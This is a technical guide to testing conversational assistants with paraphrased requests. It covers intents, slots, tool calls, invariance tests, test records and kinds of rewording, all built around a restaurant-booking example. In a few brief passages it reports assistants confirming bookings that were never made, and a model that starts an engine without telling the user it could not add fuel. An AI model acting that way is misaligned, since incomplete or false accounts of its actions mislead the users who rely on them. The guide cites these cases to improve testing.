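# Testing conversational assistants with hand-written paraphrases: intents, slots and multi-step requests

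## How an assistant turns a request into an action

A conversational assistant is a program that takes a typed or spoken request in ordinary language and acts on it, for example by booking a table, playing a song or looking up a flight. Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri and Google Assistant made these programs familiar in the 2010s, and developers now build many of them on large language models like the one behind ChatGPT. People word the same request in many ways, and the assistant should do the same thing each time. Testers check this by writing a request, rewording it by hand and comparing what the assistant does with each version. To write such a test or understand a failure, a tester needs to know the steps between the request and the action, because a change of wording can cause errors at several of them.

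One request will serve as the example: "Book a table for four at Luigi's on Friday at 7."

### From the request to the reservation

If the user speaks, a speech recogniser first turns the sound into text. A typed request skips this step. The transcript may differ from what a person would type, with no capitals and with numbers as words, as in "book a table for four at luigi's on friday at seven". *Snips Voice Platform* (Coucke, Saade and colleagues, 2018) describes a voice assistant for small household devices whose training sentences spell out numbers to match the recogniser's output.

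Next the assistant has to work out what the user wants. The intent is the kind of action or information the user is asking for, here `book_table`. A slot is a detail the action needs, and the slot value is its content in a given request. The Luigi's request has four slots: party size (four), restaurant (Luigi's), date (Friday) and time (7). Coucke and colleagues instead use "slot" for the value itself.

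The remaining words, "Book a table for … at … on … at …", are the carrier phrase, which the assistant uses to work out what each value means. *A Survey of Intent Classification and Slot-Filling Datasets for Task-Oriented Dialog* (Larson and Leach, 2022) gives the request "find me flights going to Orlando from Detroit on Friday". An assistant could find Orlando and Detroit with a list of city names, but it needs "going to" and "from" to identify the destination. In the Luigi's request, "for" marks four as the party size, and the second "at" marks 7 as an hour.

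The assistant still has to convert "Friday" into a date that a booking system can use. Snips, the company behind the voice platform, does this in a separate step that turns a phrase like "tomorrow evening" into a full date and time. If the user makes the request on Monday 7 December 2026, Friday is 11 December. The "7" in the request presumably means 19:00, but it could also mean 07:00.

The assistant then sends the details to the booking system and gives a reply such as "You have a table for four at Luigi's on Friday at 7 pm." Fulfilment means carrying out everything the request asks for. It can fail even when the assistant has understood every word, for example because the restaurant is full. The assistant may also confirm a table that nobody reserved, so testers check fulfilment in the restaurant's reservation list.

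### The older design: a classifier and a tagger

For years the standard way to find the intent and the slots was to train one model component for each. A classifier picks the intent from a fixed list, and a tagger puts a label on every word. For the Luigi's request the classifier should return `book_table`, and the tagger should return this:

| Book | a | table | for | four | at | Luigi's | on | Friday | at | 7 |
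|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | O | O | O | B-party_size | O | B-restaurant | O | B-date | O | B-time |

B marks the first word of a slot value, I marks any further word of the same value ("San Jose" would get a B and then an I), and O marks a word outside every slot. The O words make up the carrier phrase. The developer chooses how to divide up the slots. For restaurant bookings, Coucke and colleagues use a single time-range slot, while the table above has separate slots for the date and the time.

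Chen, Zhuo and Wang (2019), in *BERT for Joint Intent Classification and Slot Filling*, put both components on top of one network, BERT, which turns a text into vectors (lists of numbers). Write $h_0$ for the vector that stands for the whole request and $h_n$ for the vector of word $n$. Then

$$y^{\text{intent}} = \text{softmax}(W^i h_0 + b^i), \qquad y_n^{\text{slot}} = \text{softmax}(W^s h_n + b^s)$$

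where $W$ and $b$ are numbers that the model learns in training, and softmax turns raw scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training pushes up the probability of the correct intent and the correct labels together:

$$p(y^{\text{intent}}, y^{\text{slot}} \mid x) = p(y^{\text{intent}} \mid x) \prod_n p(y_n^{\text{slot}} \mid x)$$

Each label depends on $x$, the entire request, because BERT computes each word's vector from all the words around it. This matters to a tester because changing only the carrier phrase can change the label on "Luigi's".

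Slot values can also affect which intent a model chooses. In Chen and colleagues' test data, one user looking for a film showing writes "need to see mother joan of the angels in one second". An earlier model failed to recognise the film title and chose the intent for booking a restaurant, while the BERT model identified both the title and the intent correctly. Chen and colleagues suspect that BERT had learned the title from Wikipedia, which was part of its training text.

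Researchers measured this design mostly on two datasets, ATIS and SNIPS. ATIS (Air Travel Information System) consists of flight queries from the early 1990s. For some of these queries, two human experts stood in for the system and wrote the database queries themselves. The usual version has 5,871 requests and about two dozen intents. SNIPS has 14,484 voice assistant commands and seven intents, including playing music, asking about the weather and booking a restaurant. The company Snips gave online workers an intent and some slot values, asked them to write a matching sentence, and kept the sentence if at least two of three other workers approved it.

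On ATIS, Chen and colleagues' model found the right intent for 97.5% of the test requests, but it got both the intent and every label right for only 88.2%. On SNIPS, the two figures were 98.6% and 92.8%. The lower figure is closer to what a user would notice, because one wrong detail is enough to make a booking wrong.

### The newer design: a language model that writes a tool call

In the newer design, a general language model does both jobs. The developer gives it a list of functions, and the model answers a request with a tool call, a structured instruction that names one function and fills in its arguments. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao et al., 2025) uses "function calling" and "tool use" interchangeably for this ability. Its benchmark has become roughly as standard for testing tool calls as ATIS and SNIPS were for testing classifiers and taggers.

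OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's guide for developers, sets out the sequence. The application sends the model the user's request together with a definition of each function: its name, a description of when to use it, and its parameters with their types. The model returns a tool call. For the Luigi's request it should look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "book_table",
  "arguments": {
    "restaurant": "Luigi's",
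    "party_size": 4,
    "date": "2026-12-11",
    "time": "19:00"
  }
}
```

The application, not the model, then runs the function that makes the booking. It sends the output back to the model, which writes the reply to the user or makes further calls. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* describes the same process for functions that the developer defines, although Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers.

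Side by side, the two designs handle the example as follows.

| Part of the request | Classifier and tagger | Language model with functions |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of action | intent `book_table` | function `book_table` |
| Party size | label on "four" | argument `party_size`: 4 |
| Restaurant | label on "Luigi's" | argument `restaurant`: "Luigi's" |
| Date | label on "Friday"; a later step finds the date | argument `date`: "2026-12-11" |
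| Time | label on "7"; a later step finds the hour | argument `time`: "19:00" |
| Carrier phrase | label O on each word | does not appear |

An intent corresponds to a function and a slot to an argument. *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (Schlapbach, 2026) maps intents to tools, and required slots to required properties of a tool's input, in the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools. *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling* (Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor, 2025) calls the filling of arguments "slot filling".

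The idea is older than tool-calling language models. *Towards Scalable Multi-Domain Conversational Agents* (Rastogi, Zang and colleagues, 2019) presents a dataset, built at Google, in which every service lists the calls it supports as intents, each with required and optional slots, and describes them in plain language. A model could then handle a new service by reading the descriptions, with no new training. The system may not make a call until it has a value for every required slot. In an example from the group's slides of the same title (Zang, Rastogi and colleagues, 2019), a diner asks for a table at a restaurant called Cascal at 6 pm but leaves out the party size, so the assistant asks how many people are coming.

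Because of this correspondence, one test case can serve both designs, but they fail in different ways. A tagger can only label words in the request, while a language model writes the values itself, so it can turn "four" into 4 but can also write a value the user never gave. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor found made-up arguments among the errors when they gave models extra functions similar to the right one. OpenAI's strict mode forces a call to fit the function's definition, which can guarantee that the party size is a number but not that it is four. By default, the model may also return no calls, one or several. A correct date depends on the application telling the model what day it is, so a wrong date for "Friday" may be the developer's mistake and unrelated to the wording.

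### Why the test needs a second wording

If the assistant books the table at Luigi's correctly, it may be able to book tables however people ask, or only when the request starts with "Book a table for". We can't tell which from one success. Testing a hundred tasks with one wording each leaves the same uncertainty. An assistant that passes 90 of them may handle those 90 tasks in any wording, or it may have passed because the test happened to use wordings it could handle.

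The Snips parser, for example, first tries patterns built from the training sentences, with a gap for each slot value. It uses statistical models to find the intent and the slots only if no pattern fits. The patterns get every training sentence right by construction. A developer who trains the assistant on the Luigi's sentence and then tests it with the same sentence is therefore testing only the patterns, while a user who words the request differently may be relying on the statistical models.

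The usual safeguard against such inflated scores is held-out data, meaning examples that developers keep back from training. It helps only to a degree, because it comes from the same collection as the training data and shares its patterns of phrasing. Larson and Leach report that in ATIS, the great majority of departure and arrival cities come straight after "from" and "to". A tagger that has learned little more than those two words will do well on the ATIS test set, and its weakness will show only when a passenger says something like "I'm in Denver and need to be in Boston tonight."

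Having many sentences for each intent is not enough either. SNIPS has around two thousand per intent, but the usual scores count each sentence separately, and two requests with the same intent often ask for different things. One of the restaurant requests is "Book an italian place with a parking for my grand father and I". If an assistant fails on that request but succeeds on the one for Luigi's, the cause could be the phrasing, the parking requirement or the mention of the grandfather.

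In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) measured how much a single accuracy figure can hide. They tested two networks, BERT and its relative RoBERTa, that had been trained to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. On the standard test, BERT scored 91.1% and RoBERTa 91.3%. The researchers then paired questions with light rewordings, such as "Can I gain weight from not eating enough?" and "Do you think I can gain weight from not eating enough?" BERT failed on 69% of these pairs and RoBERTa on 25%. The percentages don't carry over to assistants, because matching questions is a different task from booking tables, but two assistants with similar accuracy could well differ in the same way.

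A tester can reveal such a gap by giving the assistant two wordings of the same task. For example, the Luigi's request could be reworded as "Can you get us into Luigi's on Friday at 7? There are four of us." The intent and all four slot values are the same. The tester also keeps the assistant and its functions the same, and resets the reservation list between runs so that the first request can't take the last free table. If the first wording succeeds and the second fails, the assistant is able to make this booking, so the failure must come from the wording or from chance. Chance is a possible cause because a language model can respond differently to identical words on two runs.

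The output often shows whether a paraphrase caused an error in the intent or in a slot. If the user asks to book a table and the assistant calls a function that only searches for restaurants, it got the intent wrong. If it books a table for two instead of the requested number, it got the intent right but lost a slot value, perhaps because the paraphrase moved the party size to a separate sentence.

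Ribeiro and colleagues call this kind of check an invariance test. It passes if the result stays the same when only the wording changes, though their definition also covers any other change to the input that should not affect the answer, such as a different city name in a complaint to an airline. They adapted it from metamorphic testing in software engineering, where the tester checks a relation between outputs instead of checking each output against a known answer. This saves work because nobody has to write down the right answer first.

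The two Luigi's requests give the same result if they produce the same intent, the same slot values once the assistant has converted "Friday" to a date, and the same reservation. Their rows of labels will differ because the words differ, and the replies may also differ harmlessly. For a tool call, the same result means the same function with equivalent arguments, which is also the standard that Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor apply to paraphrases.

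The invariance test checks only that the assistant does the same thing for both requests. An assistant that books Luigi's for two people both times passes, and so does one that books a table whatever anyone asks. A useful test case therefore also specifies the expected result and includes contrast requests, such as one to cancel the table at Luigi's, for which booking would be wrong.

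## Writing the base request and its expected result

The base request is the first wording of a test case, and the tester paraphrases it to make all the others. If nobody would make that request, paraphrasing it is wasted work. If its expected result is wrong, an assistant that behaves correctly will fail on every wording. Both problems take the least work to fix before the paraphrasing starts.

### Crossing functions with abilities

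One practical way to choose requests is to list the assistant's functions, list the abilities that users' requests call for, and cross the two in a grid. For an assistant that manages restaurant bookings, part of the grid could look like this:

| Ability | Book a table | Change a booking | Cancel a booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates and times | "… on Friday at 7" | "Move Luigi's to Saturday" | "Cancel Friday's table" |
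| Numbers | "… for four" | "Make it six, not four" | "Cancel both my bookings" |
| Names | "… at Luigi's" | "Put it under Dana's name" | "Cancel Luigi's, keep Bella's" |
| Negation | "Anywhere but Luigi's" | "Don't change the time, just the day" | "Don't cancel Luigi's" |
| Earlier turns | "Book the second one" | "An hour later, please" | "Actually, cancel that" |
| Missing details | "Book a table at Luigi's" | "Move my booking" | "Cancel my booking" |

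Some cells need a conversation or account set up before the test. "Actually, cancel that" can't be interpreted without an earlier turn, and "Cancel my booking" lacks a detail only if the user has more than one booking.

With these six abilities, an assistant with 30 functions has 180 cells, which is a lot to fill by hand when each base request also needs paraphrases. The tester can rank the cells by how often users make such requests and how much harm a mistake does. Suppose 900 requests a week name a day for a new booking and 10 tell the assistant not to cancel something. If the tester rates the harm of a wrong date at 3 out of 5 and that of a lost table at 5, multiplying gives 2,700 and 50, so dates come first. But a tester who follows this ranking strictly might never get to "Don't cancel Luigi's", where a mistake means the user could lose a table they can't get back. It makes sense to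 reserve at least one test case for every action the user can't undo.

### CheckList, the method behind the grid

The grid adapts CheckList, the method Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Accuracy*. CheckList's rows are ten language abilities, including vocabulary, names, negation, the order of events and who did what to whom. Ribeiro and colleagues encourage testers to add their own. The columns are three types of test: the invariance test described earlier, the minimum functionality test and the directional test. The tester needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so the method also works on a product whose internal workings are secret.

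A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known answers that test one ability, like a unit test in programming. A directional test changes the input in a way that should move the answer in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet about an airline should not make a model rate the tweet as more positive. For the Luigi's request, checking the reservation against a known answer is a minimum functionality test. Replacing "four" with "six" is a directional test, because only the party size should change.

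CheckList also has templates, which produce many examples by filling gaps in a sentence with words from lists. They are less useful for the tests described here because a template like "Book a table for {number} at {restaurant}" varies the slot values but not the carrier phrase, which a paraphrase needs to change.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried the method on commercial services that judge whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. These are some of the failure rates:

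| Test | Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality: plain opinions | "I despised that aircraft." | 4.0% | 15.0% | 2.8% |
| Minimum functionality: negated criticism | "The food is not poor." | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
| Minimum functionality: negation at the end | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% |
| Invariance: a different place | "Cuba" becomes "Canada" | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
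| Directional: an added insult | "You are lame." | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |

The table shows that mature products could fail at very simple things. It doesn't show how often customers got a wrong answer, because the researchers published the tests with high failure rates. Microsoft's team already had benchmarks for negation, among other things. In a session of about five hours with the researchers, the team thought up roughly 30 tests, ran about 20 and found many bugs it hadn't known about.

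In a separate study, 18 people with experience in language processing spent two hours each testing BERT on matching questions. They rated each problem they found from 1 (not a bug) to 5 (no model with this bug should be in production). People without guidance found an average of 2.2 bugs that they rated 3 or higher, compared with 5.5 for people given a list of abilities to test and 6.2 for people given both the list and templates. The templates raised the number of examples per test from 5 to 198, but most of the increase in bugs found came with the list. With six people in each group, the difference between 5.5 and 6.2 may be due to chance. Participants wrote only minimum functionality tests, so the study didn't measure how many bugs people find by rewording.

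The failure rates are dated, since the researchers tested the commercial services in November 2019, but the method is still in use. *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to language models that learn a task from examples in the prompt, and tests GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash with nine kinds of change to the input. One of the paper's examples shows how easily an expected result can be wrong. The formal rule for negation calls for the opposite answer, but the example changes "common to find a penguin in Miami" to "not uncommon", which means nearly the same.

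*LLMORPH* (Cho and Ruberto, 2026) automated this kind of testing. It applied 36 rules for changing inputs to four benchmarks and tested three language models in more than 561,000 runs, without human-labelled answers. At that scale, a faulty rule could spoil thousands of results before anyone noticed, but a tester who writes a few dozen cases by hand can check each one.

### Finding requests that people make

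Each cell of the grid still needs a request in someone's words. Usage logs are the best source if the tester can get them, because they show what people ask for and how often. ServiceNow, a maker of workplace software, advises its customers to export users' messages along with the intents the system predicted, remove duplicates and correct the wrong predictions by hand. The correction is essential because a tester who copies the predictions into the expected results will count each of the assistant's past mistakes as a correct answer.

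Logs can also supply the situation around a request. *TraceDance* (2026), for example, builds tests from recorded sessions of AI agents and describes one that stops a recording after 17 messages and checks what an agent does next. But logs leave out requests that users have stopped making because the assistant never got them right.

Help pages and advertisements cover functions that few people have tried, and an outside tester may have few other sources. But the developers may well have trained or tuned the assistant on that wording, since it is their own. Some claims, such as "understands you like a friend", are also too vague to test. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026), which turns developers' published safety claims into tests, starts by separating out the claims that a tester can check from outside. A tester who did the same here would keep a claim like "books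 tables at thousands of restaurants".

Interviews can reveal needs that appear in neither logs nor advertisements, but people don't reliably remember the words they used. It works better to give them a situation and let them make the request. The ATIS flight queries were collected this way. Larson and Leach reproduce one of the prompts, in which the participant has to find out the type of aircraft on a flight from Cleveland to Dallas that leaves before noon. Participants can still copy the wording of a prompt like that. For Luigi's, the tester could show a calendar with Friday evening marked and a photo of four friends, so that participants have to come up with the phrase "table for four" themselves.

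Of the 40 datasets that Larson and Leach surveyed, most contain sentences written by paid online workers or generated from templates, and far fewer contain requests from real users. Almost none include a separate set of requests that the assistant can't handle. ServiceNow recommends that 15–20% of the requests in a test set match no intent. For an assistant that only manages bookings, "Have Luigi's deliver two pizzas" would be one such request.

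### One complete test record

The right response to a request depends on the circumstances as well as the words, so the tester has to write down both. Amazon's *Natural Language Understanding Annotation Set REST API Reference* describes a minimal record for testing Alexa, containing the request, a reference time, the expected intent and the expected slot values. Amazon no longer supports the tool that ran these tests, according to its list of *Deprecated Features*, but the format is still reasonable for testing a classifier and tagger.

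A test of an assistant that acts on requests also needs a starting state and an expected final state. *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024), a set of 1,032 test scenarios from Apple, defines each scenario by the state of the simulated phone, the opening messages, the available functions, the events that must happen and the events that must not. If a forbidden event occurs, the whole scenario scores zero. Apple's newer benchmark, *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), compares snapshots of the simulated device from before and after the run, and checks the differences against the changes that the scenario calls for.

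A record for the Luigi's request along these lines could look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Request | "Book a table for four at Luigi's on Friday at 7." |
| Earlier conversation | None |
| Clock | Monday 7 December 2026, 10:00, New York time |
| Device | Phone in New York, online, location switched on |
| Account | Test user, signed in; one reservation, for two at Bella's on Saturday 12 December at 20:00 |
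| Restaurant directory | One Luigi's, open 17:00–23:00, no deposit, with a free table for four on Friday at 19:00 |
| Functions | `search_restaurants`, `book_table`, `change_booking`, `cancel_booking` |
| Intent | `book_table` |
| Slot values | restaurant: Luigi's; party size: 4; date: 2026-12-11; time: 19:00 |
| Acceptable alternatives | Searching before booking; asking once for confirmation and booking after a "yes" |
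| Forbidden actions | Changing or cancelling the Bella's reservation; making more than one new reservation |
| Final state | One new reservation with the slot values above; the Bella's reservation unchanged |
| Reply | Tells the user that the table is booked, with no wrong details |

The opening hours show that "7" means 7 pm, because Luigi's is closed at 07:00. The test includes the reservation at Bella's to check that the assistant doesn't change or cancel it by mistake. The scoring has to treat different forms of the same slot value, such as "7 pm" and "19:00", as equal.

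Keeping the checks separate also lets the tester see whether an assistant booked the wrong table or booked the right one and described it wrongly. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for customer-service agents, has separate groups of checks for the database, the agent's actions, what the agent tells the customer and conditions written in ordinary language.

Even well-known benchmarks contain wrong expected results. For *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed 496 runs on four tool-calling benchmarks and disagreed with the official verdict on 92. In one case, a traveller wanted to cancel two reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights would cost. The agent correctly answered $708 ($402 plus $306), but it failed because the benchmark required the answer to contain "1628", a total that included the flights the traveller was cancelling.

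A second person can often catch such errors by carrying out the request by hand. In Lu and colleagues' work, one annotator wrote a scenario and the other played the assistant to check the required and forbidden events.

The opposite error is a test that the assistant can pass without doing anything. *Veritas* (2026) identifies 23 tasks in τ²-Bench on which an agent that takes no action gets full marks. Running each record against a dummy assistant that never acts is a quick way to catch this error. The dummy fails the Luigi's record because the new reservation is missing.

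### Why the clock and the restaurant list must stay fixed

Suppose the tester leaves the clock out of the record and runs the test again on Monday 14 December. "Friday" now means 18 December, but the record still expects the 11th. An assistant that correctly reserves a table for the 18th fails, because the test accepts only a date that has already passed.

Amazon's reference page contains a similar error. Two of its sample requests mention Monday, and both have Thursday 29 August 2019 as their reference time. One row correctly gives the date as 2 September, but the other gives 30 August, a Friday, so an assistant that interpreted both requests correctly would fail the second of these tests.

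The weekday to which the tester sets the clock also affects the expected result. *An Empirical Approach to Temporal Reference Resolution* interprets a weekday as the next one after the date of the conversation, so "Wednesday at 2" said on Monday 19 August means 2 pm on 21 August. Under that rule, "Friday" said on the morning of Friday 11 December means the 18th, although many people would mean that evening. Setting the clock to a Monday avoids this ambiguity about "Friday".

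*PACE* (2026), which tests whether assistants notice hidden conflicts in requests, treats a booking that falls in the past as an invalid case and recommends repairing it with a different relative date or an explicit one. An explicit date gives the same answer whenever the test runs, until the date passes. But "on 11 December" no longer tests whether the assistant can work out which day "Friday" is. Where possible, it's better to set the clock to a fixed date and use that date in what the application gives the language model, in the booking system and in the expected result.

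A live restaurant directory causes the same kind of trouble. If a second Luigi's opens a mile from the first, an assistant is right to ask "Which Luigi's?", but it fails a record that expects an immediate booking. An assistant that takes the first search result may pass by luck. The tester can prevent this by using a saved copy of the directory that lists only one Luigi's. If that isn't possible, the request can include the street name.

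### When to expect a question

The two Luigi's restaurants suggest a general rule. The expected result should be a clarifying question if the action needs a detail that is missing or ambiguous and the assistant can't settle it from the conversation, the account, the clock or its functions. If it can, the expected result is the action. If no answer from the user would make the action possible, the assistant should decline and explain why.

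*Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives annotators similar guidelines, including a warning not to default to a question out of caution. An assistant fails if it asks "How many people?" after the user has said "for four".

A request can lack something other than a slot value. *GIST-CMTF* (2026), a method for deciding which tools an agent should see, has separate clarifying steps for an unclear goal, an unidentified entity and a missing permission. If the user already has a table at Luigi's, "Sort out Luigi's for Friday" has an unclear goal, because it could mean changing the booking or cancelling it. If there are two restaurants called Luigi's, the assistant also has to find out which one the user means. If Luigi's charges a $50 deposit, the assistant should get permission before paying it.

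The expected result is sometimes open to argument. In *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (2026), a user says "fill up my car" without giving an amount, and the expected result is a question. The model Qwen3-8B asks how many litres the user wants. But "fill up" normally means a full tank, so the question is right only if the assistant can't find out how much fuel the tank will take. In a related scenario, the user asks the assistant to add fuel and start the engine, but the fuelling function is unavailable. The same model starts the engine and never tells the user that it can't add fuel. Asking about the amount would not have helped, so the expected result has to be that the assistant refuses the fuelling part of the request.

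The easiest way to write a case in which the assistant should ask a question is to start from a complete request and remove one detail. *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (2026) instructs a language model to keep the request almost the same but leave out one detail, then write the assistant's question and the user's answer. A person can follow the same steps. Without "for four", the Luigi's request becomes "Book a table at Luigi's on Friday at 7." The assistant should ask for the party size, the tester answers "Four", and the final state is the same as in the full record.

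If the base request omits a detail the assistant needs, the tester should write down that detail, its correct value and the question the assistant should ask. The grading instructions in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) use these three items, and they give full marks only if the agent asks for the detail and uses the answer in its later tool calls. Before replying, the tester should check that the assistant has asked the question and that the reservation list is unchanged. Checking the list alone is not enough, because it would also be unchanged if the assistant had ignored the request.

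## Rewording the request without changing its meaning

A variant is a rewording of the base request that should get the same result. The record for "Book a table for four at Luigi's on Friday at 7" specifies that result, so the tester has to find other ways of asking for it. There are too many to try them all, so it helps to list the kinds of rewording, because each kind tends to test a particular part of the assistant.

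### Thirteen kinds of rewording

| Kind | Variant | What it strains |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "Reserve a table for four at Luigi's on Friday at 7." | Intent: the assistant may know the action only as "book" |
| Syntax | "Can you book a table for four at Luigi's on Friday at 7?" | Intent: the assistant may answer "Yes, I can" and stop there |
| Order of details | "On Friday at 7, book a table at Luigi's for four." | Slots: a tagger may expect the party size right after "table" |
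| Word form | "Make a table booking for four at Luigi's on Friday at 7." | Choice of function: "booking" is also part of `change_booking` and `cancel_booking` |
| Abbreviation | "Book a table for four at Luigi's on Fri at 7." | Conversion of the date |
| Indirectness | "Four of us would love to eat at Luigi's on Friday at 7." | Intent: no word names the action |
| Formality | "I should be grateful if you would book a table for four at Luigi's on Friday at 7." | Intent: the action comes late in the sentence |
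| Length | "We haven't all been out since June, so book a table for four at Luigi's on Friday at 7." | Slots: "June" could pass for the date of the booking |
| Emotion | "I'm so fed up. Book a table for four at Luigi's on Friday at 7." | Intent: the assistant may offer sympathy and no table |
| Grammatical slip | "Book a table for four at Luigi's in Friday at 7." | Slots: the wrong preposition introduces the date |
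| Regional English | "Book a table for four at Luigi's Friday at 7." | Slots: many Americans leave out "on", and "Luigi's Friday" could be a name |
| Hesitation | "Book a, um, table for four at, uh, Luigi's on Friday at 7." | Speech recogniser, then slots |
| Self-correction | "Book a table for two, no, four at Luigi's on Friday at 7." | Slots: the request contains a party size that the user has withdrawn |

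Some of these variants are easy to get wrong. A longer version must not add a requirement. "It's Dana's birthday, so book a table…" might lead an assistant to add a note about the birthday to the reservation, and the tester would then have to decide whether that counts as an error. In British English, "half seven" means 7:30, so it can't replace "7". People hesitate when they speak, but many speech recognisers delete "um" from the transcript, so typing "um" into the assistant may test something that never happens in use. Testing the recogniser itself requires somebody to say the sentence aloud.

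### Hints, fragments and pasted messages

An indirect request expresses what the user wants as a hint, a need or an observation, without a command or direct question. "Four of us would love to eat at Luigi's on Friday at 7" still contains all four slot values, but the assistant has to infer the action from the situation. A user who says this to a booking assistant is almost certainly making a request, though a cautious assistant might reply "Shall I book it?" The record for the Luigi's request already allows one such question.

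An indirect request is different from one that leaves out something the user cares about. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested 16 models on 205 scenarios in which the right action depends on unstated requirements, such as privacy or accessibility, that the assistant can discover by exploring its environment. The best model passed 48.3% of them. "Book us somewhere nice on Friday" is this kind of test if one of the four diners uses a wheelchair and the user's calendar mentions it. It needs its own base request and expected result, because the assistant would still have to find the unstated requirement if the user phrased the request more directly.

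How often do people phrase requests indirectly? Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, classified 2,000 English prompts from ChatGPT conversations that users had shared publicly, half from 2023 and half from 2025. Nearly all the prompts asked for information or for a task. As shares of those, the forms were:

| Form | A Luigi's version | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | "Book a table for four…" | 34.1% | 28.0% |
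| Question seeking information | "Does Luigi's have a table for four…?" | 32.3% | 31.4% |
| Statement | "I need a table for four…" | 17.6% | 19.8% |
| Question asking for a task | "Can you book a table for four…?" | 8.5% | 5.2% |
| Fragment | "table for four luigi's friday 7" | 4.3% | 9.0% |
| Pasted material, no instruction | A friend's message: "Luigi's, Friday at 7? There'll be four of us" | 3.9% | 7.6% |

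The columns add up to slightly more than 100% because a few prompts combine a command with a question. Šekrst and Karlić count the last four forms as indirect, which gives a rise from 34.3% to 41.7%. This report uses the word more narrowly and treats "Can you book a table?" as a direct question. Most of the growth came from fragments and pasted material. Over the same period, politeness markers such as "please" fell from 16.2% of these prompts to 10.9%.

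People share conversations that they find successful or amusing, and few of these were about restaurants. More than half of the prompts also continued an earlier exchange, where fragments are natural. But among opening prompts that asked for a task, the share that named the action also fell, from 67.6% to 55.4%. A tester who writes only complete, polite sentences will miss the forms of request that grew fastest.

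### The carrier phrase and the slot values

Most of the variants in the first table change the carrier phrase and leave "four", "Luigi's", "Friday" and "7" as they were. The exception is "Fri", which changes how the user writes a slot value, but the value is still Friday 11 December. The time can likewise be written as "7 pm", "19:00" or "seven in the evening".

These two kinds of change are best kept separate because they test different steps. If the assistant fails on "Reserve", it probably chose the wrong intent. If it fails on "seven in the evening", it probably chose the right intent but failed to find or convert the time. A tagger, for example, has to label four words as the time instead of just one.

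Rewording a value can also add information. "Seven in the evening" rules out 07:00, while "7" does not. This makes no difference in the Luigi's record, because the restaurant is closed in the morning. But an assistant might need to ask whether "a taxi at 7" means morning or evening. It would not need to ask about "a taxi at seven in the evening", so the second request is not a variant of the first.

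Replacing "four" with "six" changes the expected result, so that isn't a variant either. The values still deserve some thought. Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, point out that generated requests about shares tend to mention a few famous companies, such as Apple. They suspect that a model could turn a famous company's name into its stock symbol but fail on an obscure one. "Luigi's" is a very well-known restaurant name, and a second base request with an unusual name would show whether good results depend on using a familiar one.

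### Changing one thing at a time

Consider again the variant "Can you get us into Luigi's on Friday at 7? There are four of us." It replaces the verb, turns the command into a question and moves the party size into a sentence of its own. If the assistant books a table for two, the moved party size is the obvious suspect, but the variant alone can't prove it. Three more variants can narrow it down:

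- "Get us into Luigi's on Friday at 7 for four."
- "Can you book a table for four at Luigi's on Friday at 7?"
- "Book a table at Luigi's on Friday at 7. There are four of us."

If only the last one fails, the tester has found the cause. If all three pass, the changes may cause the failure only in combination, and the tester can try them in pairs.

Real users change several things at once when they reword a request, so a suite of only single-change variants would be unrealistic. A sensible order is to run natural, mixed variants first and write single-change variants when something fails.

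Strictly limiting the change can also produce unnatural English. *Say It Another Way* (2025) has language models reword sentences by making one kind of change, such as replacing prepositions. One model turned a family "with young kids" into one "alongside young kids", which human annotators marked as unrealistic. Another model went beyond prepositions and changed "within 30 minutes" to "within the span of 30 minutes". When a single change can't produce a natural sentence, it's better to allow a second small change and note it in the record.

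### Why writers copy, and how banning words helps

If you ask a colleague for five other ways to say "Book a table for four at Luigi's on Friday at 7", several will probably contain "a table for four at Luigi's". Keeping most of the example's words is the quickest way to finish, and those words are certain to be right. Larson, Zheng and colleagues (2020) saw this in *Iterative Feature Mining for Constraint-Based Data Collection to Increase Data Diversity*, where they paid online workers five cents per paraphrase. For "What is the capital of Florida?" the workers wrote sentences like "what is florida's capital".

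Such paraphrases make a weak test for the same reason as held-out data, because they share the phrasing of the training sentences. Larson and colleagues therefore took the copied words away:

1. Show workers an example sentence for each intent and collect paraphrases with no restrictions.
2. Train a simple model on everything collected so far, and find the words it relies on most to recognise each intent.
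3. Ban those words for that intent and ask for new paraphrases. The form rejects any answer that contains a banned word.
4. Go back to step 2 and lengthen the list.

For step 2, they used a linear support vector machine, a classifier that gives every word a weight for every intent. A word has a high weight if it appears much more often with that intent than with the others. They ignored rare words to avoid chance results. Each list applies to the whole intent, so workers who paraphrased requests for music could use neither "play" nor "hear", even if the example contained only one of them.

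People's paraphrases depended on which word was banned. When they couldn't use "florida", they wrote "the sunshine state" and left the rest of the question alone. When they couldn't use "capital", they asked for "the seat of government". When they couldn't use "what", they had to restructure the sentence, as in "tell me the name of florida's capital". Banning a minor word like "what" can therefore be a better way to get new syntax than banning the word that seems most important.

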